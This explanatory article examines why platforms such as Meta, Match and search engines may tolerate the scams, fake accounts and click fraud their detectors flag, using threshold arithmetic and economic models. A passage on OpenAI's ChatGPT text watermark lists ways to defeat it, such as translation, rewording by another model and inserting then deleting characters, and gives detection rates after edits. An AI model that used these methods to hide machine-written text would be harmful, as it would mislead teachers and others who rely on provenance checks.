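# When operators profit from the abuse their own AI detectors are meant to catch

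## How can a company profit from the abuse its own detector is meant to catch?

In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began charging higher prices to advertisers whom its software rated as likely scammers. It banned advertisers only when the software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, so the rest could keep buying ads. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this in November 2025 from internal company documents. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told him that the surcharge, or "penalty bid", makes suspicious advertisers less competitive in Meta's ad auctions, and that testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

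Meta's position is common. Social networks, advertising exchanges, dating sites and music services all run automated systems to find abuse, and they can also earn money from that abuse, directly or indirectly. Each time such a company (the operator) meets a suspicious customer, it has to decide whether to give up income to protect other people. The conflict is older than the internet. Newspapers and other media inflated their circulation to raise ad prices, and an outside body, the Audit Bureau of Circulation, came to verify print publishers' numbers (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020, *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*).

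### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is software, usually a machine-learned classifier, that scores how likely each account, ad, visit or play is to be abusive. Engineers train it on past cases that people have labelled abusive or legitimate, and it learns which features go with each label. The score has no effect until the operator chooses a threshold above which it will act and an action to take, such as a ban, a human review, a warning or a higher price.

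No detector separates abuse from legitimate cases perfectly, so every threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate case that the operator treats as abuse, and a false negative is abuse that it lets through. Suppose a platform has 1,000 advertisers, 100 of them scammers. Its detector's scores are accurate on average, so about 70% of the advertisers scored around 70% are scammers. The counts below are invented to show the pattern.

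| Operator bans at a score of | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned (false positives) | Scammers still buying ads (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 93 | 44 | 7 |
| 50% or more | 80 | 17 | 20 |
| 80% or more | 57 | 5 | 43 |
| 95% or more | 29 | 1 | 71 |

Every row uses the same detector. Raising the threshold from 50% to 95% spares 16 honest advertisers from a ban and lets 51 more scammers stay. People who care about scam victims and people who care about wrongly banned shopkeepers will disagree about that trade, but it gives the company 67 more paying customers. A penalty bid would apply to these same 67 advertisers, about three-quarters of whom are scammers.

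A high threshold does not prove a bad motive. A wrongful ban can cut a small business off from its customers, so an operator that wanted only to be fair might also choose 95%. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell from the threshold whether the operator is being fair or protecting its profits.

### Who pays and who loses

In scam advertising, the fraudster is the platform's customer and the viewer is the victim. Horwitz tested this in November 2025. He wrote ads asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return (more than 14,000% a year) and told three advertising agencies that he did not intend to follow Meta's rules. All three took his business for a fee and a commission. On a budget of about $300, his ads reached more than 20,000 users and drew more than three dozen inquiries. He told the people who inquired that he was a reporter. If the scheme had been real, Meta and the agencies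 would have kept their revenue while the people who answered lost money. Those people would have had no bill to dispute with Meta because they never bought anything from it.

In ad fraud, the advertiser is the victim, because it pays for views and clicks that no interested person made. The fake viewers are often a botnet, a network of malware-infected computers that load pages and imitate a person scrolling. One such network, 3ve, used more than 1.7 million machines, and its discovery in 2018 led to the first criminal charges for advertising fraud. Other fraudsters lie about where an ad will appear. The *Financial Times* found space on its own site for sale in 25 ad exchanges, although it sold none that way. Agencies, exchanges and ad networks stand between the advertiser and the website, and according to Gordon and colleagues, small advertisers have to trust these partners even though they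 get paid whenever detection fails. They cite a 2009 proof by Kenneth Wilbur and Yi Zhu that, under general conditions, a platform's revenue can rise when it misses ad fraud, even if advertisers expect some fraud and lower their bids.

Most fake accounts pay a social network nothing, but they add to its user count, which advertisers use to judge its reach and investors use to judge its growth. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Meta estimates that less than 5% of its daily users consist solely of "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam, and acknowledges that disabling such accounts may reduce the number of daily users it reports. Under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta reported acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025.

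On music services that divide one royalty pool among artists in proportion to plays, artificial streams take money from other artists while the service keeps its usual share. The service may gain nothing from the fraud, but it loses less than the artists do when it fails to look for it.

### Where the operator's interest can enter

Revenue can influence the result in five places: the definition of abuse, the threshold, the action after a flag, the budget and staff, and the published figures. Only the threshold is a setting of the detector itself, so an engineer who inspected just the software would miss the other four.

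A company decides what counts as abuse before it trains a detector to find it. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that 23% broke the company's rules and that the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to documents that Reuters obtained. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from scammers posing as large technology companies. If the training labels follow the letter of the rules, a detector learns to treat cases like these as legitimate. They are then never counted as false negatives, and lowering the detector's threshold won't reliably catch them.

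Changing the detector's threshold affects revenue immediately. An operator that counts only its own gains and losses will tend to set the threshold higher than one that also counts victims' losses.

A detector can work well and still fail to protect users, depending on what the company does after it flags an account. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Match Group, the owner of the dating site Match.com, where anyone could make a free profile but only paying subscribers could reply to messages. The FTC alleged that when Match's system flagged an account as likely fraudulent, the company withheld that account's emails from subscribers but still sent non-subscribers notices such as "You caught his eye", which invited them to pay to see who had written. By the FTC's count, about 2.25 million non-subscribers received about 4 million messages from June 2016 to May 2018 that Match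 would have withheld from subscribers. About 90% of the flagged accounts turned out to be fraudulent, according to the complaint as summarised in Inside Privacy's *FTC Secures $14 Million Settlement with Match Group Over Deceptive Subscription Practices*.

If the allegation is right, Match had identified the scammers and used the same flag to protect one group of people and to sell subscriptions to another. The agency's most striking number comes from Match's own analysis, which recorded 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of a notice about a fraudulent message. That number overstates the effect of the notices, because some of those people would have subscribed anyway.

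The allegation never came to trial. Match replied that the agency had misrepresented internal emails and relied on "cherry-picked data", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*. In March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the two counts about fraudulent accounts (order in the PacerMonitor docket). He held that Match had immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC* (Morris, 2025) reports the settlement that ended the case in August 2025. Its terms deal with guarantees, cancellation and billing disputes.

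How good the detector can become depends on its budget and staff. It needs fresh labelled examples, computing time, and people to review borderline cases and read complaints. According to a planning document for early 2023, Meta had laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. The company was putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that managers told safety staff to limit their own use and merely "keep the lights on". Stone said that Meta had since greatly expanded the number of people who work on scam ads. Managers can also set a revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much income an enforcement team may cost the company. A team that has reached it must stop banning people, however good its evidence is.

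Published figures influence what outsiders ask for. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. None of these figures shows how many scam ads stayed up, though Meta promises fuller data on scams in later reports. Meta also publishes "enforcement precision", which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines as the percentage of removals that were correct. In the table above, raising the threshold from 50% to 95% raises precision from 82% to 97%, but it also raises the number of scammers who remain from 20 to 71.

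Gordon and colleagues warn that a firm selling fraud detection may overstate the amount of fraud to win clients. Companies that sell ads have the opposite incentive and may understate it to reassure advertisers.

### Tuning, tolerance and neglect

Missed abuse alone is not evidence of any of this, because fraudsters study detectors and adapt to them, and those who stay in business are the ones who are hard to catch. When the operator does bear some responsibility, it helps to know what kind.

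Deliberate tuning means someone chose a definition, threshold or action to keep revenue from abuse the company could have stopped. To show it, an accuser needs a record of the decision and the reason for it. The claim against Match alleged deliberate tuning.

Tolerance means the company has measured the abuse it misses and decided to accept it. In February 2025 Meta's managers wrote that they would not try to raise the quality of ads from Chinese advertisers to the level of the rest of the world, and would instead aim to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. Stone acknowledged to Reuters that the company had made this choice, and said it did so to concentrate on the highest-risk harms to users everywhere. That could justify the choice, since no enforcement team can do everything.

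A company can neglect abuse without deciding to. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The staff hoped to cut that to no more than 75%. The 96% looks like neglect, but the 75% goal is closer to tolerance, because by then somebody had counted the misses and picked an acceptable number, even though the goal was an improvement for users.

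Whether abuse got through because of neglect or because managers deliberately set a high detection threshold matters in court, because a claim that a company knowingly exposed people to fraud requires evidence of what it knew. The cause also affects the remedy, since more staff will fix neglect but do little about a threshold set high on purpose.

### What abuse costs the operator

Operators also have reason to fight abuse, because a network full of scams eventually becomes worse for both advertisers and users, and the operator loses money. In its filing, Meta lists two risks to its advertising income together: enforcing its ad policies can reduce revenue, and so can losing marketers because of illegal or illicit content on its services. It also warns that failing to act on illicit practices by advertisers could erode confidence in its brands.

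Government lawsuits add to the cost. On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, following Santa Clara County in California, which sued in May. The state alleges that Meta lets the ads continue because they bring in substantial revenue (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants civil penalties, restitution for consumers and the surrender of the profits (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said that it ignores the full range of the company's work against scams. The sums in state cases can be large. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion in a data privacy case.

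How far such pressure restrains an operator is partly a question for theory. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, modelled a marketplace that takes a commission *c* on every sale and labels each seller good or bad. An honest seller delivers the goods and earns *r* − *c* on a sale. A cheat keeps the money and earns 1 − *c*, which is more, because *r* is less than 1. The platform gives the good label to a share α of the honest sellers and a share β of the cheats. (The paper calls β the false positive rate, because the label in question is "good". For a detector of cheats the same mistake is a false negative.)

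In this model the platform earns more as β rises, because mislabelled cheats make enough extra sales to more than replace the commission lost from the honest sellers they drive out. The gain lasts only while α(*r* − *c*) > β(1 − *c*), meaning that honest sellers still earn more on average than cheats when buyers trust the label. Beyond that point buyers stop buying and revenue falls to zero. With the paper's illustrative values, *r* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.72, and with α at 0.9, the market survives until β reaches about 0.42. If accuracy costs nothing to change, the most profitable policy at that α is therefore to label about four in ten cheats as honest. A platform that can set its own commission, however, may profit most from a high fee and an accurate system, because a high fee leaves honest sellers so little margin that only reliable labels keep them in the market.

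The restraint in the model depends on buyers knowing α, β and the proportion of honest sellers, so that they notice when the labels become worthless. Someone who sees an investment ad on Facebook doesn't know these numbers, and neither does a small business that pays for clicks.

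## Why might an operator leave abuse in place that its detector has flagged?

Whether an operator should ban a flagged account depends on the losses from banning a legitimate user and from leaving an abuser active. These losses determine how likely abuse must be before a ban is worthwhile, so the threshold depends heavily on whose losses the operator counts.

### The most profitable threshold

Call the cost of banning a legitimate account *L* and the cost of leaving an abusive one in place *H*. If the account is abusive with probability *p*, a ban has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, because it is a mistake only when the account is legitimate. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of *pH*. The ban is cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

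*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If wrongly banning a user is as bad as missing an abuser, the operator should ban an account whenever the probability of abuse is over 50%. That threshold rises to 95% if a wrongful ban is nineteen times as bad.

If an operator counts only its own money, *L* is mainly the income an honest customer would have brought. *H* is the expected cost of penalties and lost goodwill from keeping an abuser, minus the revenue the abuser brings. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of a fine of 10,500 counts as 105.

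Suppose an honest customer and an abuser each bring in 100, and leaving the abuser in place costs the operator 105 in expected penalties and lost goodwill. Then *L* is 100, *H* is 5 and the threshold is 100/105, or about 95%. If that cost were 100 or less, *H* would be zero or negative and a ban would never pay, even for an account the operator knew to be a scam. If the cost doubled to 210, *H* would be 110 and the threshold would fall to about 48%. Small changes matter most near the break-even point, where raising the cost from 105 to 120 would lower the threshold to 83%.

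The calculation for society includes the victims' losses. Suppose an abuser takes 300 from the people it defrauds. The 100 it pays the operator is only a transfer, so it drops out of the sum, leaving *H* at 300 and the threshold at 25%. A wrongful ban may also harm society by more than the operator's lost 100, since a shopkeeper loses sales and customers lose a shop. If that harm is also 300, the threshold is 50%.

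The table applies these four sets of costs to the imaginary platform with 1,000 advertisers, 100 of them scammers. Each figure is the combined cost of wrongly banning honest advertisers and leaving scammers on the platform. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

| Ban at a score of | Operator, penalties 105 | Operator, penalties 210 | Society, wrongful ban costs 100 | Society, wrongful ban costs 300 |
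|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 4,435 | 5,170 | **6,500** | 15,300 |
| 50% or more | 1,800 | **3,900** | 7,700 | **11,100** |
| 80% or more | 715 | 5,230 | 13,400 | 14,400 |
| 95% or more | **455** | 7,910 | 21,400 | 21,600 |
| Never | 500 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

With penalties of 105, a 95% threshold for banning costs the operator 455 and banning nobody costs it 500, so the operator has almost no reason to run a detector. The same threshold costs society two to three times as much as the best threshold in the table.

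Making the operator repay its victims would not bring the threshold all the way down to 25%. If it had to repay all 300, *H* would be 200, because it would still keep the abuser's 100, and the threshold would be 33%. To reach 25%, the operator would have to give up the 100 too. In its suit against Meta, Rhode Island asks for both restitution and the profits.

A surcharge on suspects, such as Meta's penalty bid, increases the revenue an operator earns by not banning them. In the first example, where *H* is only 5, an extra 5 from each abuser would be enough to make a ban unprofitable at any score, provided the abusers keep buying. If the higher price drives them away, the surcharge has some of the same effect as a ban.

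Meta's threshold for a ban was 95%, which would be the most profitable threshold under the costs in the example. This doesn't establish Meta's motive, because an operator that ignored its revenue would choose the same threshold if it put the harm of a wrongful ban at 5,700 and the harm of a missed scammer at 300.

### When abusers and buyers respond

So far this section has treated the number of abusers as fixed, but people have more reason to cheat when they know the operator won't ban them. *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (Dery, Hermel and Jelnov, 2019) models an app store where a developer can buy fake reviews. The store takes a commission, receives an imperfect alert when an app reaches the top rating, and then decides whether to ban it. If the commission on a top-rated app is worth more than the reputation the store loses by keeping a cheat, the store never bans a flagged app and the developer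 always cheats. This is the case where *H* is negative, except that the abuser now responds to the operator's policy.

If the reputation loss is larger than the commission and the alert catches enough cheats, the developer cheats some of the time and the store bans some of the flagged apps. A higher commission then leads to more cheating, because the developer tries to recover it with a better rating. Dery and colleagues advise a store with a good detector to publish its error rates, since developers who expect to be caught will cheat less.

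Buyers can respond too, as they do in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's marketplace, where a platform takes a commission *c* and gives the good label to a share α of honest sellers and a share β of cheats. A buyer gains *r* from an honest sale and loses 1 to a cheat, and sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. When nearly all sellers are honest, buyers ignore the labels, so cheats earn more and their number grows. When honest sellers become scarcer, buyers insist on the good label, which honest sellers get more often, and honesty pays again. The market settles at the point where buyers are indifferent about buying from a seller with a bad label. The honest share of sellers there is

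(1 − β) / [*r*(1 − α) + (1 − β)]

An indifferent buyer in the model tosses a coin, so a seller with a bad label makes half as many sales as one with a good label. A cheating seller who gets the good label by mistake doubles its sales, so the platform's revenue rises with β.

The gain is small, however. With *r* at 0.85 and α at 0.9, raising β from 0 to 0.4 cuts the honest share from 92% to 88% and raises the proportion of visits that end in a sale from 91.5% to 91.9%. The platform's revenue rises by about half a percent, while the average buyer's gain falls by 12%. A platform that is worse at recognising honest sellers gains more. If α is only 0.6, the same change in β raises revenue by about 5.5% and cuts the buyers' gain by more than half, as long as the commission is low enough for the market to survive. If α is 1, the platform gains nothing from mislabelling cheats.

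The gain also ends abruptly. With α at 0.9 and a commission of 0.72, trust collapses if β passes about 0.42. More sellers cheat until fewer than about 35% are honest, at which point the good label no longer reassures buyers and they stop buying. Revenue drops from close to its maximum to zero, with no gradual decline to warn the platform. A platform unsure where the limit lies would be foolish to go near it for a gain of half a percent.

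These results assume that accuracy is free. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also consider a platform that gets basic accuracy for free, perhaps from ordinary user ratings, and must pay for anything better. In their example, the free system gives the good label to 60% of honest sellers and 40% of cheats, and the cost of improving on it rises without limit as accuracy approaches perfection. With the commission fixed at 0.45, the most profitable policy over a wide range of values is to pay to raise both figures, so that more cheats get the good label along with more honest sellers.

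Spending to identify cheats more accurately does raise the platform's profit when it sets its own fee. In the paper's examples, the most profitable fee is usually more than 80% of what an honest seller receives. Buyers do better under this arrangement and sellers do worse. Competition from other platforms and ordinary shops would stop most companies from charging so much.

A higher fee leads to more cheating in the app store but better labels in the marketplace. One likely reason is that the two operators make their decisions at different times. The marketplace fixes its error rates in advance, and sellers react to them. After each alert, the app store decides whether to impose a ban, which would cost it a commission.

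### Click fraud and falling bids

Unlike viewers of scam ads, advertisers who pay for clicks set the price they are willing to pay. In 2006 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, argued that advertisers would notice bad clicks and lower their bids, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". A year earlier the company's finance chief, George Reyes, had called for quick action because he thought click fraud could threaten the business model.

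*Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) tests whether falling bids solve the problem, using a model of an auction in which two advertisers bid for one ad slot and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click. If both know that 20% of clicks will be fake, both cut their bids by 20%. An advertiser who would have paid $1 for a real click now pays 80 cents, so 100 clicks cost $80, the same as it would have paid for the 80 real ones. Advertisers lose nothing and the search engine's revenue stays the same. Its profit may still fall, because it pays a share of the money to the websites where the fake clicks happened.

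Schmidt's argument holds in that case, but it depends on everyone knowing the amount of fraud. When the advertisers have to guess, the result depends on how evenly matched they are. Two similar advertisers bid close to what the slot is worth to them, so the winner has a thin margin and caps its budget in case fraud is heavy. The search engine then earns less than it would without fraud. An advertiser with much more at stake than its rival sets no cap, because losing the slot would cost it more than the fake clicks do. The search engine then earns more than it would without fraud, and the extra comes out of the winner's profit.

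Wilbur and Zhu expect undetected click fraud to lower a search engine's revenue from generic search terms and raise it from brand names. They cite a hotel chain whose Google ads cost $61.71 per reservation on generic terms and $2.76 on terms that included its brand. Such a company would tolerate many fake clicks on its own name. A search engine may therefore do best by filtering strictly for some keywords and loosely for others, and an advertiser who checked only the generic terms would see nothing wrong.

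Rivals can also click on the winner's ad to use up its budget and take its place. A low budget cap limits what the winner loses to websites that fake clicks, but makes it easier for a rival to displace it. In one version of Wilbur and Zhu's model, the search engine's revenue rises with the number of clicks the rival makes.

An operator may leave flagged abuse in place because its search engine has no competitors. Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, modelled a market of publishers, advertisers and several ad networks, the companies that place ads on publishers' sites, and concluded that the networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Weis, who worked at Google, told a symposium at Brown University that a network with better filtering can gain a competitive advantage (*Competition & Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*). Google had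 an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if advertisers can compare networks and move their money to the one that sends them fewer fake clicks.

Publishers give search engines another reason to filter well. Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, found that a search engine harms itself by undercounting invalid clicks, because undercounting weakens the reward for publishers who generate clicks honestly. They conclude that search engines, publishers and advertisers all benefit from better filtering.

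How much a network invests in detection also depends on who settles disputes. Usually the network classifies each click, the advertiser checks it with its own software, and if they disagree, the network looks again and makes a binding decision. Chen, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Can Payment-per-Click Induce Improvements in Click Fraud Identification Technologies?*, found that when this last check is expensive, as it is likely to be if it needs human experts, paying by the click does not give either side enough reason to improve its own detection. Giving the final decision to a third party can lead both sides to improve their everyday detectors, as well as making the rulings fairer.

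Removing dishonest publishers from an ad network does not always reduce fraud. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models a network that chooses both how strict its detector is and how much to pay publishers. A stricter detector wrongly rejects more honest traffic, so the network may have to raise its payments to keep honest publishers. If a law or a purge removes some of the dishonest publishers, the network may relax its detector, and the dishonest publishers who remain can then commit much more fraud. In George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026), Min Chen advises advertisers to audit their results with outside tools rather than rely only on the network's reports.

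### Can reputation correct the problem?

In all these models, reactions such as buyers leaving or advertisers bidding less restrain the operator. For people to react this way, victims have to see the abuse, trace it to the operator and be able to leave.

Advertisers often don't know whether they have been defrauded. In a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies that Wilbur and Zhu quote, 42% said they had been victims of click fraud, 21% said they had not, and 38% did not know. Sales figures are little help. eBay believed that its Google search ads brought in extra sales until researchers switched the ads off in some cities. The measured return was minus 63%, mainly because people who would have clicked the ad clicked eBay's free search result instead. Gordon and colleagues also describe 25 experiments with display ads, each on at least 500,000 people, in which the range of uncertainty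 around the return was usually more than 100 percentage points wide. With results that uncertain, an advertiser could not tell from its sales whether a filter had let through an extra 5% of fake clicks.

Continued spending is weak evidence that advertisers are satisfied. Wilbur (2023), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, argues that most advertisers' choices do not reveal what they value, because the people involved have conflicting incentives and ad effects are hard to measure. He makes an exception for advertisers who aim for direct results, buy their own ads and try to measure how many sales the ads add. Those advertisers could discipline an operator, and if an auction has enough of them, other advertisers may benefit too.

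An advertiser who finds fake clicks can usually trace them to the company that sold the ad, because the bill lists it. Search engines normally refund advertisers who bring evidence, and in 2006 Google paid $90 million to settle a click-fraud lawsuit. Learning why the filter missed the clicks is harder. If a search engine explained its detection methods to advertisers, fraudsters would learn them too, so advertisers have to trust the search engine or hire another company to check. Publishing error rates, as Dery and colleagues suggest, would reveal much less to fraudsters than publishing methods.

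Advertisers lose a lot by leaving a seller that has most of the audience. In late 2007 Google had 64% of search clicks, Yahoo had 22% and Microsoft had 6%, so an advertiser who gave up Google also gave up most of its potential customers. The strong incentive to fight fraud found in some models depends on advertisers having somewhere else to go.

Concern for its reputation restrains an operator even less when the victim is a viewer. Someone who loses savings to a fake investment scheme may not connect the loss to an ad they saw weeks earlier. If they do, and close their account, the platform loses only the small income it earned from showing them ads. The scammer keeps paying, and other users have no way of learning what happened. Abuse is even harder to notice for investors who rely on a network's user count, because they can't see the fake accounts.

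Public reports and lawsuits can add up many small losses and tie them to a named company, which individual victims can't do. This raises the penalty side of *H*. But reports and lawsuits come late, and an operator that expects them to be rare will heavily discount the penalty.

### When detection itself drives customers away

An operator can also lose money from having a detector, whatever threshold it chooses. OpenAI faced this possibility with a tool that identifies text written by ChatGPT. The tool relies on a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words that software can recognise later. Teachers wanted a way to catch students who handed in ChatGPT's work as their own, and those students were among OpenAI's users.

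In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had been discussing its ChatGPT watermarking tool for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about one. Internal documents described it as 99.9% effective, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways to show users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarks.

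In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a *Journal* passage quoted by Willison (2024). But Columbia Journalism Review reports that nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users would be "turned off" by the technology, and Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less. Answers like these tend to overstate what people will do, and users who cut back might not leave entirely. Still, a company that expected even a small part of that loss would have had a reason to wait. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), worries about the business model were the likely cause of the delay.

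OpenAI gave different reasons in an August 4, 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. It wrote that the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking for a special character between the words and then deleting it. The company worried that a detector could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. It also noted that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations across a large volume of text. It had given priority to marking images and audio, which were widely considered riskier.

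These are real objections, and arithmetic supports the one about volume. At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. OpenAI could also have had a commercial motive, because the decision that protected students from false accusations also protected the company from losing users. The published reasons do not mention the survey.

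OpenAI has since added an invisible watermark to images, in May 2026, and to audio, in July, with a public tool for checking both. In October it announced a text watermark in the European Union "to comply with the EU AI Act" (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*). The law requires companies that provide generative AI to make generated text identifiable by machine. The text watermark covers ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in the EU, and business customers who use the models through its API can opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

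OpenAI's text watermark detector still has technical limits. At a target false positive rate of 1%, it catches about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, but it is releasing the watermark in the EU because the law now requires it. The release doesn't explain why OpenAI held the tool back in 2024, since a company can think a flawed detector is not worth offering and still release one when the law requires it. OpenAI is giving researchers access to the text detector first, so the teachers who wanted it will have to wait.

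## What do Meta's internal documents show about its detection of scam ads?

Much of what outsiders know about Meta's handling of scam ads comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained. Employees in finance, legal affairs, lobbying, engineering and safety wrote these strategy memos, revenue projections, plans and presentations to managers over about four years. Reuters published investigations based on the documents on November 6, December 15 and December 31, 2025. Jeff Horwitz wrote them, with Engen Tham as co-author of the main December 15 story, about Meta's advertising business in China. The work won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it.

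The public has seen the documents almost entirely through Reuters's quotations and descriptions, so readers can't check what surrounds a quoted line. Some record decisions, but others contain proposals or rough estimates, which are weaker evidence of what Meta did. Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the documents give only a "selective view" and misrepresent how the company deals with fraud. He disputes what several of them mean but doesn't call any of them fake in the replies Reuters printed. The lawsuits add little independent confirmation because Santa Clara County's complaint draws on the same documents, as did earlier litigation by the Consumer Federation of America, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

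### How much scam advertising did Meta think it carried?

Meta's staff produced several estimates, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | Ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods | Late 2024 |
| 15 billion a day | Showings of "higher risk" scam ads, which have clear signs of fraud | December 2024 |
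| $7 billion a year | Revenue from those higher-risk ads | Late 2024 |
| 22 billion a day | Scam attempts that involve no paid ad, such as fake dating profiles | December 2024 |
| One third | Share of successful scams in the US that involved Meta's platforms | May 2025 |

The 10.1% estimate drew the most attention and is the least reliable. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that staff made it to check the company's planned spending on fighting fraud, that it included "many" legitimate ads, and that Meta later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give.

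Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said at a London advertising conference in February 2026 that "real scams" might have brought in 3% to 4% of Meta's revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026). She said the 10% estimate also included suspicious ads that nobody had shown to be fraudulent, and ads from honest businesses that scammers seemed to be copying. Counting all of these ads as scams does overstate fraud. If 1,000 advertisers each have a 40% chance of being scammers, about 400 of them are, so counting all 1,000 gives a total two and a half times too high.

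Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so Amin's range works out to between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion. The $7 billion that staff attributed to higher-risk scam ads is 4.3% of that revenue, so Meta's public and private estimates nearly agree. Someone who distrusts the $16 billion headline figure can still accept that Meta earned roughly $5 billion to $7 billion from scam ads in 2024. Some of the difference between that amount and $16 billion is gambling and banned goods, which Amin's range appears to leave out.

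The 15 billion is the number of times the ads were shown, so an ad shown to a million people counts a million times. Meta earned $7 billion a year from them, or about an eighth of a cent each time one was shown.

In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach to scam enforcement. They then settled on targets for reducing the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first step cuts the share by more than a quarter, which is substantial even if the starting figure was too high. The last step is so small that if Meta's total revenue grows by more than about 3.5% in 2027, the company can meet that target and still earn more from prohibited ads than it did the year before.

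### What happened after the software flagged an advertiser

Reuters reported that much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's internal warning systems had already flagged. Meta let them continue because their scores were below the 95% it required for a ban.

Reuters describes no document that explains why Meta chose 95%. Meta may have feared ruining honest businesses, but a company with that fear could still ask an advertiser who scores 80% for identity papers, limit the advertiser's budget or pause the ads until an employee has reviewed them. Meta's staff described a different measure, the penalty bid, as a centrepiece of the effort to reduce scams.

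The penalty raises the price that a suspected scammer must pay to win an ad auction. In a simplified example with invented prices, the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. An honest shop bids $8 in two separate auctions, each against a different suspected scammer. One scammer is willing to pay up to $10 and the other up to $15. Without a penalty, each scammer wins and pays $8. If Meta counts a suspect's bid at two-thirds of its value, a suspect has to pay $12 to beat the shop. The first scammer drops out and the shop gets that slot. The second still wins, so Meta sells one scam ad instead of two, but for $12 instead of $8.

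Horwitz found the same mixed effect in the documents. With the penalty, Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, which would offset some of the lost revenue. Scammers can afford the higher price if they take enough money from each victim, so the penalty probably drives out the petty frauds first and leaves the ones that cost their victims most.

If scam reports and ad revenue both fell in testing, as Stone said, Meta did not introduce the penalty simply to earn more from scammers. But the test he described compared having the penalty with not having it, so it can't show how many more people a ban would have protected. The comparison with a ban is the one that matters for an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster.

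Meta also used the penalty when it had little doubt that an advertiser was breaking its rules. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from one customer, Beijing Tengze Technology, broke its rules against deceptive practices. The company was on an internal list of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, along with American Express and BMW. Meta charged the company higher prices and kept selling it ads. Reuters visited the company's registered address and found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but did not say when.

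Meta could also ban advertisers that accumulated strikes, which it recorded when it caught them breaking the rules. According to a 2024 document, Meta had to flag a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before it blocked the account. Some larger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could accumulate more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

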